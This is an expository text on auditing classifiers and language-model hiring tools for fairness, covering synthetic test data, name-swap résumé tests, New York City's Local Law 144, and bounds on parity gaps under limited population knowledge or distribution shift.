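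Bastani and colleagues also suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive if no population model is available. The auditor then doesn't have to guess who will apply, but must know each applicant's group, and an unfair classifier could make decisions for some time before VeriFair detected it. On the FairSquare problems, VeriFair needed between about 5,000 and 524,000 imaginary applicants to produce a result, so a small lender could wait years for one with the same level of certainty.

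## Testing on constructed inputs

Many auditors can't write down a full population model, but they can make test cases and run the classifier on them. For a credit model, the test cases might be imaginary applicants assembled from two incomplete datasets. For a language model that screens job applicants, they might be copies of one résumé under different names. Both tests produce acceptance rates, but how well these describe real applicants depends on how the auditor made the cases.

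### Joining two incomplete datasets

A bank may know its customers' savings and occupations but not their race, while a census publishes occupation and race but not savings. Neither source alone shows how a model that uses savings treats people of different races. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, join the two sources through the feature they share. The simplest version of their method creates each synthetic person in three steps:

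- draw an occupation, using the average of its shares in the two datasets;
- draw savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records of people with that occupation;
- draw a race from the census figures for the same occupation.

The auditor then runs the model on many of these synthetic records and counts its decisions. Because the records include outcomes, the auditor can also estimate error rates.

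The method assumes that savings and race are unrelated among people with the same occupation:

P(savings, race | occupation) = P(savings | occupation) × P(race | occupation)

Savings can still be a proxy for race in the synthetic data, but only because some occupations have both higher savings and a different racial mix. Neither dataset can confirm that savings and race are related only through occupation, since neither records both for the same person.

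The blind lending rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and everyone is a manager or a clerk. According to the bank's records, 80% of managers and 30% of clerks earn at least 50 thousand. According to the census, 60% of A and 40% of B are managers. All three populations below fit both sources exactly:

| Population | Managers earning 50 or more (A / B) | Clerks earning 50 or more (A / B) | Gap |
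|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes equal within each occupation | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% | +0.10 |
| A earns more within each occupation | 90% / 65% | 45% / 20% | +0.34 |
| B earns more within each occupation | 70% / 95% | 15% / 40% | −0.14 |

The joined data gives a gap of 0.10 in every case. More records from the bank or the census would not reveal the error. But if the lender approved people by occupation alone, the joined data would give the correct gap for all three populations. The assumption therefore causes less error when the model's decisions depend mostly on the shared feature.

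Ramineni and colleagues also tried two variants. One makes the same assumption but keeps the first dataset's proportions instead of averaging the occupation shares. The other assumes that the population consists of several hidden types of people and that all features are independent within each type.

### How close the estimates came

To test the method, Ramineni and colleagues held back 30% of each of three complete datasets as real test data. They split the columns of the rest into two datasets with one feature in common, then trained decision trees on the dataset without the protected attributes. The table shows how far the synthetic data's ratio of acceptance rates was from the real ratio. Each range covers six versions of the synthetic data, one for each combination of three joining methods and two choices of shared feature. The last column is for synthetic data generated as if all features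 were independent.

| Dataset and attribute | Error with joined data | Error with independent features |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.211 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.138 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.390 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.669 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.195 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.024 |

Joining worked well on COMPAS, and on the Adult data it usually worked far better than independence. But an error of 0.16 could make a model with a true ratio of 0.90 appear to fail the 80% rule. For sex in the Adult data, the hidden-types method was off by at least 0.154 and the other two by at most 0.047. An auditor with no real data for comparison would not know which method to trust.

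For age in German Credit, joining was hardly better than ignoring every relationship between features. Ramineni and colleagues write that their synthetic data still outperformed the baselines, but two of its six versions had larger errors than the independent data. The comparison is also noisy because the real test set had only 300 people, about 57 of them aged 25 or under.

The good results on COMPAS may not carry over to a real audit. The shared feature was one of the COMPAS software's risk scores, which probably had a strong influence on the predictions. No census publishes those scores. Both halves of each dataset also described the same population, whereas a bank's records and a census may describe different ones. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the separate sources and suggest trying real public data next. An outside auditor who has only the model would also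 have to find a substitute for the bank's records.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) dropped the independence assumption in a follow-up paper, also called *Beyond Internal Data*, and considered every population that fits both sources. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no features, the possible demographic parity gaps spanned a range of 0.57 on average. Much of the apparent precision of a single estimate therefore comes from the independence assumption rather than the data.

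### Changing names in a template

An employer can use a language model as a classifier by giving it instructions and a résumé and asking whether to interview the candidate. The model's input domain is all possible text. Uniform samples from this domain would almost always be gibberish, so they would reveal nothing about how the model treats applicants.

Auditors write a template with blanks and fill them with different names, pronouns or stated attributes. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers matching résumés under different names.

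Each résumé appears under names from both groups, so the groups have identical qualifications. The difference in interview rates therefore measures unequal treatment but leaves out the effect of proxies, as equal weighting does for tables of data. For example, a model that ignored names but favoured a hobby more common among men would show no gap.

### What realistic context changes

Earlier studies of this kind found that telling a language model not to discriminate largely removed racial and gender bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompts looked more like those an employer might use.

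They started with material from two earlier studies. One supplied 116 short scenarios that a language model had written about hiring, credit and similar decisions. The other supplied real résumés, of which they used 111 from information technology. They added details about a company, such as Meta or General Motors, to these simple prompts: its name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the results are averages over the four.

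The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open-weight models Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 and Mistral-24B. In one comparison of four models, all four showed minimal bias with the simple prompts but favoured Black candidates, by up to 11%, when the prompts included Meta's details. The largest difference in interview rates in the study was 12%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in newer ones.

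The change may occur because a stricter hiring standard puts more candidates near the borderline, where a slight preference can alter the decision. That would not explain the effect of company descriptions, and Karvonen and Marks found that combinations of details could change the bias unpredictably. Context does not always matter this much. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations but found biases of only 1% to 2%.

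In another test, Karvonen and Marks found bias even when the résumés had no names. They added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). However, a college signals prestige and location as well as race.

Their best evidence that race played a part comes from changing the models' internal activity. They used separate synthetic scenarios to find patterns of activity associated with race, then neutralised those patterns while the models read the résumés. The bias from college names fell significantly. Across all their tests, neutralising the patterns for race and gender reduced bias to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. An auditor needs access to a model's internals to do this. The models' written reasoning was no substitute, because it contained neutral-sounding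 justifications for biased decisions.

### Bias or sensitivity to wording

Language models also react to changes that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises template tests for assuming that any difference between two outputs comes from the changed attribute, and uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose changing a candidate's name alters 6% of decisions, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning alters 5%. Most of the 6% could be ordinary instability. Some models even give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, because they generate text partly at random.

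This instability affects the share of changed decisions more than the gap in interview rates, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out. It is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, which consistently favoured the same groups.

### A certificate for a stated set of prompts

An auditor can make a template test more rigorous by stating exactly which prompts it covers and how often each one occurs. For example, the auditor might combine 111 résumés, 20 pairs of names, four sets of instructions and ten company descriptions into 88,800 pairs of prompts, and give each pair equal weight. If the decision doesn't change within any of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that it changes in fewer than 0.3% of all the pairs. VeriFair's method could certify the ratio of interview rates in the same way.

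The certificate does not cover an eleventh company. A certificate for the simple prompts used by Karvonen and Marks could have been correct even though the same models favoured Black candidates by up to 11% when the prompt described Meta. The certificate also stops applying if the employer rewrites its instructions or the developer updates the model.

As with Themis, a larger domain doesn't require more queries, so the auditor could cover many more companies with the same number. But an average over many companies can hide a serious problem at one of them. With 100 equally weighted companies, a changed share of 0.3% overall could mean 30% at one company and none at the others. An employer should therefore ask for a separate result for its own prompts.

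### New York City's rule on test data

New York City's Local Law 144 permits constructed inputs in some official audits of hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the conditions in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule defines "test data" as any audit data that does not come from using the tool on real candidates or employees, and gives three examples:

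| Employer's situation | Data it may rely on |
|---|---|
| About to use the tool for the first time | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| Six months of use, with too little data for a statistically significant audit | Its own historical data pooled with other employers', or test data |
| Three years of use, with enough data | Historical data only |

The department does not define "enough". DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions, leaves that decision to the independent auditor and sets no requirements for the test data. It also directs employers who do not collect demographic data to the same exception. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex might be able to use test data every year.

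Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit, a summary of its results and the date it began using the tool. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. It must also include each category's selection rate and *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any category. If the audit used test data, the employer must explain in the summary why it didn't use historical data and how the test data was generated or obtained. The employer must keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool. Local Law 144 requires no action if the ratios are low, although other discrimination laws still apply.

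The choice of test data can determine the result of an audit. Suppose a hiring tool works like the blind lending rule, and its real applicants resemble the population where A is richer. It selects 70% of A and 40% of B, an impact ratio of 0.57 for B. If the auditor tests the tool on identical résumés for both groups, the ratio is exactly 1.00. The audit rule appears to allow this if the employer had too little historical data and describes the résumés in the summary.

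Such an audit fits poorly with one reading of the law's purpose. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on an earlier draft of the rule, says the law requires employers to account for how their tools behave toward "the actual population of job seekers". Weak enforcement also makes disclosure a weaker safeguard. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

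### Connecting the results to real applicants

A constructed test gives a result for the inputs the auditor chose. To apply that result to real applicants, the auditor needs evidence about the parts they invented. For joined datasets, the invented part is the assumption that the features are unrelated within each occupation. A small survey that recorded income, occupation and group for the same people could check this assumption. In the lender example, surveying 100 managers from each group would almost certainly reveal the difference between 90% and 65% earning at least 50 thousand.

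For a language model, the employer could supply the instructions it actually gives the model, its job descriptions and recent applicants' résumés. The auditor could then change the names on those résumés and measure how often the decision changes, without knowing any applicant's race or sex. Other clues to race or sex, such as colleges, would remain, so the test could miss some unequal treatment. Measuring the gap in interview rates between groups would still require knowing each applicant's group, because qualifications may differ between groups.

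New York's yearly audits could provide some of this evidence. An employer that relied on test data for its first audit may have enough historical data for a later one. Comparing the two audits would show how well the constructed inputs predicted the tool's effect on real candidates. The city does not require employers to include that comparison in the summary they publish.

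## Bounds when something is known about the population

An auditor can often find some facts about the people a model will be used on, such as a table of incomes for each group, but not enough to write a full population model. The auditor can then consider only the populations that fit those facts, and report the smallest and largest gap among them. Considering every possible population would leave the facts unused, and the worst-case gap would nearly always be 1.

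### The lender with published income bands

Suppose a statistics office publishes incomes in three bands. In group A, 30% earn less than 40 thousand, 20% earn from 40 up to 60, and 50% earn 60 or more. In group B the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The two-threshold lender approves everyone in A who earns at least 40, which is exactly 70%. In B it approves the 30% in the top band, plus anyone in the middle band who earns at least 50. The table doesn't show how many people that is, so B's acceptance rate is between 30% and 50%, and the gap is between 0.20 and 0.40. If applicants have the same incomes as the people in the table, the auditor can conclude without any individual records that the lender favours A by at least 20 percentage points.

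For larger problems, the auditor divides the domain into cells, each small enough that the model gives all members of the same group the same answer there. The lender needs four cells: under 40, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, and 60 or more. Write p_c for the share of A in cell c and q_c for the share of B. Let a_c be 1 if the model approves members of A in that cell and 0 if it refuses them, and define b_c likewise for B. Then

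gap = Σ a_c p_c − Σ b_c q_c

The model determines every a_c and b_c. The shares are unknown, but they must be nonnegative, add up to 1 within each group, and match the published totals (here, q₂ + q₃ = 0.20). The gap and these conditions are linear in the shares, so the auditor can find the gap's exact minimum and maximum with a linear program.

The table shows how the answer depends on what the auditor knows. The second row assumes groups of equal size. The fourth row splits the middle band at 45 and 55, with 5%, 10% and 5% of each group in the three parts. In the last row, half of the people in each group's middle band earn at least 50.

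| Known incomes | Gap, thresholds 40 and 50 | Gap, one threshold at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
| Three bands, groups combined | −0.80 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
| Three bands for each group | +0.20 to +0.40 | 0 to +0.40 |
| Five bands for each group | +0.25 to +0.35 | +0.10 to +0.30 |
| Bands with a boundary at 50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

Combined figures are nearly useless because they don't show which group the rich people belong to. Once the auditor has figures for each group, the only remaining uncertainty comes from bands that contain a threshold. An auditor who knows the model's thresholds can therefore ask the statistics office for one more number per group, the share earning at least 50, instead of finer bands everywhere.

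The auditor can also add less precise knowledge to the program. If the auditor is confident that no more members of B earn 50 to 60 than earn 40 to 50, B's acceptance rate is at most 40% and the two-threshold gap is at least 0.30. If the lender also reports approving 45% of B under the current rule, then 45% of B must earn at least 50, and the gap under the blind rule would be between 0.05 and 0.25 instead of 0 and 0.40.

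The blind rule's gap is never the larger one here, because the two rules' gaps always differ by the share of A earning between 40 and 50. The intervals in the third row don't show this because they overlap. To compare two models, an auditor should therefore bound the difference between their gaps directly.

### Separate totals leave correlations free

Finer bands don't help when the uncertainty is about how features go together. Suppose another lender approves people who earn at least 50 thousand and have never missed a payment. In A, 60% meet the income condition and 60% meet the payment condition. In B, 50% meet each. If shares s and t of a group meet two conditions, the share that meets both lies between

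max(0, s + t − 1) and min(s, t)

The lender could therefore approve anywhere from 20% to 60% of A and from 0% to 50% of B, so the gap is between −0.30 and +0.60. If the features were independent, the rates would be 36% and 25% and the gap would be 0.11, but the published totals give no reason to prefer that figure to any other in the range.

The range widens as conditions are added. If a model has ten requirements and 90% of a group meets each one, the share that meets all ten could be anything from zero to 90%. The wide ranges that Ramineni and colleagues found when they dropped their independence assumption have the same cause. A joint table solves this problem by giving the share of each group with each combination of income and payment history. Statistics offices publish such tables for only a few features at a time, so this approach suits a model with three or four inputs much better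 than one with 20.

### Inferring unfair errors from group totals

Sometimes the published totals describe a model's decisions instead of its inputs. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) gives the example of a health insurer that uses an unpublished method to label people "at risk" of diabetes. The insurer releases only the number of people labelled in each American state, and government agencies publish the true diabetes rates. The demographic parity gap between any two states can be calculated directly from the insurer's totals. Equalized odds is harder to assess because it depends on whether the insurer labelled the right people.

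For one group, let π be the share who truly have the condition and r the share the model labels positive. Let t be the model's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. Then

r = πt + (1 − π)f

This is one equation with two unknowns, so a single group's totals can't determine its error rates. Equalized odds adds the requirement that t and f are the same in every group. For example, consider two equally large regions. In the left region, 30% of people are actually positive and the classifier labels 50% positive, while in the right region both figures are 70%. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, the only solution is t = 0.85 and f = 0.35, and it is wrong about 25% of people. A classifier could also match these totals by correctly labeling every actual positive in both regions and wrongly labeling two-sevenths of the left region's negatives. It would be wrong about only 10% of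 people but would violate equalized odds. The totals therefore don't show whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds, but they do show that it can't both satisfy equalized odds and be more than 75% accurate.

Sabato and Yom-Tov measure the violation as a share of the population. They imagine a baseline with the same error rates in every group, and find the smallest share of people whom the classifier must have treated differently from that baseline. If the baseline makes errors at rate a and a group's actual rate is b, that share is

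1 − b/a if b is lower than a, and (b − a)/(1 − a) if b is higher

They apply this separately to people with and without the condition, add the results across groups, and choose the baseline that gives the lowest total. In the second explanation above, the best baseline has no false positives, and the classifier treats two-sevenths of the negatives in the left region, or 10% of all people, differently from the baseline.

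When the error rates are unknown, Sabato and Yom-Tov search for the least unfair combination of rates that fits the totals. The true unfairness can't be lower than that combination's. The problem is not a linear program, but they prove that it can be solved with a limited list of candidates and a one-dimensional search for each group. They can also minimise a weighted sum of unfairness and error, which traces the best trade-offs the classifier could have achieved between the two.

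One of their applications was identifying people with cancer among users of the search engine Bing. A simple rule labelled users positive if they typed phrases such as "diagnosed with" and the name of a cancer in the first half of 2019. They had no medical records to check the labels against, only incidence rates for each state. They dropped eight of the 18 cancers because the rule labelled far too many or too few people, and calculated bounds for the other ten. For breast cancer, the number of people treated differently must be at least 12% of the number who have the disease, and for stomach cancer at least 35%. However, the incidence rates are for all residents, not just Bing users. If Bing users in some states are unusually old, for example, part of the measured unfairness comes from comparing two different populations.

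The bounds are valid but often loose. If the statistics are accurate, a high bound proves that a classifier violates equalized odds, but a low bound doesn't prove that it is fair. Sabato and Yom-Tov built more than 800 classifiers from 1990 census data and compared the bound on unfairness between states with the true value. At the median, the bound was 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. With only two groups, as in many audits, there are two equations for the two unknowns t and f, so the statistics are often consistent with a perfectly fair classifier. On the Adult data, the true unfairness between the sexes was 5.10%, but the bound was only 0.52%.

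*Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) applies the same approach to classifiers with more than two possible outputs. The minimum cannot be calculated exactly in this case, so the paper gives a range for it.

### Populations near a reference

An auditor without reliable totals might still have a reference population, such as the applicants of a similar lender, and believe that the real population is not very different. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, limit how much the gap can grow between the two. For each input, divide its share of group A in the new population by its share in the reference, and let V_A be the variance of that ratio across the reference population. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and V_A is zero. With β_A and β_B as the acceptance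 rates in the reference population, their bound is

new gap ≤ reference gap + √(β_A(1 − β_A)V_A) + √(β_B(1 − β_B)V_B)

where both gaps are absolute values. The proof uses the fact that the change in a group's acceptance rate is the covariance between the ratio and the decision, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose the two-threshold lender's reference is the earlier population with equal incomes, where the gap is 0.10, and the real population is the one where A is richer. V_A is then 0.05 and V_B is 0.20, so the bound is 0.42, very close to the true gap of 0.40. If B is richer instead, the true gap is only 0.20 in absolute value, but the bound is still 0.41 because the formula ignores whether each group's incomes rose or fell. The formula also fails if the real population includes inputs that nobody in the reference has, since the ratio would require dividing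 by zero.

Chen and colleagues derive this bound for *covariate shift*, in which people's features change but the relationship between features and outcomes does not. The bound on acceptance rates doesn't need that assumption, because its calculation doesn't use outcomes. They also cover *label shift*, in which the share of good borrowers changes but the mix of features among good borrowers, and among bad ones, stays the same. Each group then adds to the gap at most the change in its share of good borrowers multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If those rates are 90% and 20% in both groups, and each group's share of good borrowers changes by at most 5 percentage points, the gap can grow by at most 7 percentage points. A more accurate model has a larger difference between the two rates, so its gap is more sensitive to label shift.

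Both bounds were tested on models that predict income from American census data, with sex as the protected attribute. When models trained in one state were applied to another, the covariate-shift bound on the parity gap was useful for only some of the decision thresholds tested. When models trained on 2014 data were applied to 2018 data from the same state, the label-shift bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude.

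Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use the *Hellinger distance* instead. For populations P and Q, it is

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))

The distance between two populations is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. A's incomes move a distance of 0.08 from the equal population to the one where A is richer, and B's move 0.15. Even if everyone in a group who earned less than 40 thousand moved into the top band, the distance would be only 0.41.

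Their certificate is an upper bound on the model's average loss, such as the share of wrong decisions, not on the gap. It covers every population that lies within the chosen distance and has equal *base rates*, meaning that the same share of each group has a good outcome. If only the share of people in each combination of group and outcome can change, convex optimisation gives the exact maximum. If people's features can change too, the bound may be higher than the true maximum.

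They computed the certificate for a network trained on the Adult data, and for a hypothetical "perfectly fair" model with the same average error in every combination of sex and income:

| Distance | Trained network, sizes change | Fair model, sizes change | Trained network, all changes | Fair model, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.274 | 0.266 |
| 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.559 | 0.553 |
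| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.148 | 0.828 | 0.824 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the certificate can indicate fairness. This is convincing when only the sizes change. When everything can change, the certificate's values for the trained network and the fair model differ by less than 0.01 at every distance, so the certificate mostly reflects how much change it allows.

The figures don't limit the parity gap either. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in *every* combination of group and outcome, then the parity gap and the violation of equalized odds are also at most ε. But 0.182 is an average error, and the error in one small group could be much higher. The result also applies only to populations with equal base rates, which the real one may not have.

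The same distance can bound the gap directly. If a group's acceptance rate in the reference is β, its new rate β′ must satisfy

√(ββ′) + √((1 − β)(1 − β′)) ≥ 1 − H²

Suppose each group's incomes are within 0.1 of the equal-income reference, where the lender approves 70% of A and 60% of B. A's approval rate can then be anywhere from 56% to 82% and B's from 46% to 73%, so the gap lies between −0.17 and +0.36. These bounds depend only on the reference approval rates, not on how many people fall just below the model's threshold.

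*From Fragile to Certified* avoids this by using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far people's features have to move to turn one population into another. If the 10% of B earning between 40 and 50 thousand are spread evenly across that band, raising all of them to 50 takes an average of 0.5 thousand per member of B, and B's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70%. Raising the rate another 10 points would take more than twice as much movement, because people earning less than 40 would each need a raise of over 10 thousand. The auditor sets a limit on the total movement and finds the largest gap possible within that limit. But the method keeps every person's group and true outcome fixed, so it doesn't account for changes in the share of good borrowers. Chen and colleagues found that in their census data, outcomes changed much more over time than features did.

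All these methods need a reference population. Chen and colleagues' covariate-shift bound requires the model's acceptance rates on that population, which an auditor can get by running the model on public records. Their label-shift bound and Kang and colleagues' certificate also require outcomes.

### How large the allowed set should be

The bounds approach the unrestricted worst case if the auditor allows too many populations, but with too few, the set may exclude the real population, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to it. The auditor can't choose the set by mathematics alone, but experience with models that have moved from one population to another can help.

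Taturyan and colleagues allow only the sizes of the groups to change, so they can give guarantees for every mix of groups without any data from where the model will be used. They call such changes "the primary driver of deployment bias in practice". But the groups' sizes don't affect the demographic parity gap, so they can't explain why moving a model between states in *Retiring Adult* could raise or lower that gap.

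For the Californian income model described earlier, using people from another state changed the estimated gap by about 0.13 on average, and some states differed by more. An allowed set meant to cover any other state would have to permit changes of at least 0.13. A smaller set may be enough for a model that stays in one place, because the gaps in *Retiring Adult* were much more stable over time than between states. However, the paper covered no recession years.

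Recent work suggests that the choice of model matters too. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tested classifiers that predict who has public health insurance in eight states, with 100 runs per state. Its method, CNACR, had the most equal true positive rates in every state, while three older fairness methods did little better than an ordinary classifier. A statistical test rejected equal true positive rates for CNACR in 4.9% of the 800 runs, the lowest share of any method. But CNACR predicted coverage less well in Florida, Georgia and Texas, whose populations differed most from the others. Equal true positive rates don't imply equal acceptance rates, so these results provide little evidence about the parity gap.

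Part of the variation between places is sampling error. *From Fragile to Certified* trained one model per dataset and measured its fairness on repeated samples of 1,000 records. The results varied widely even though the model and the population stayed the same. An auditor who builds the reference from a small sample therefore has to enlarge the allowed set to cover this error as well.

The auditor can report how far the population would have to shift before the model could fail, instead of choosing the size of the shift in advance. Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 0.20. Starting from the equal-income reference, the two-threshold lender is certain to stay within that limit only if each group's incomes stay within a Hellinger distance of about 0.04, which allows each group's acceptance rate to move by about 5 percentage points. The auditor can compare this distance with the distances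 between published income tables for different regions or years. If neighbouring regions are typically 0.08 apart, the lender needs a new audit before it opens a branch in one of them.
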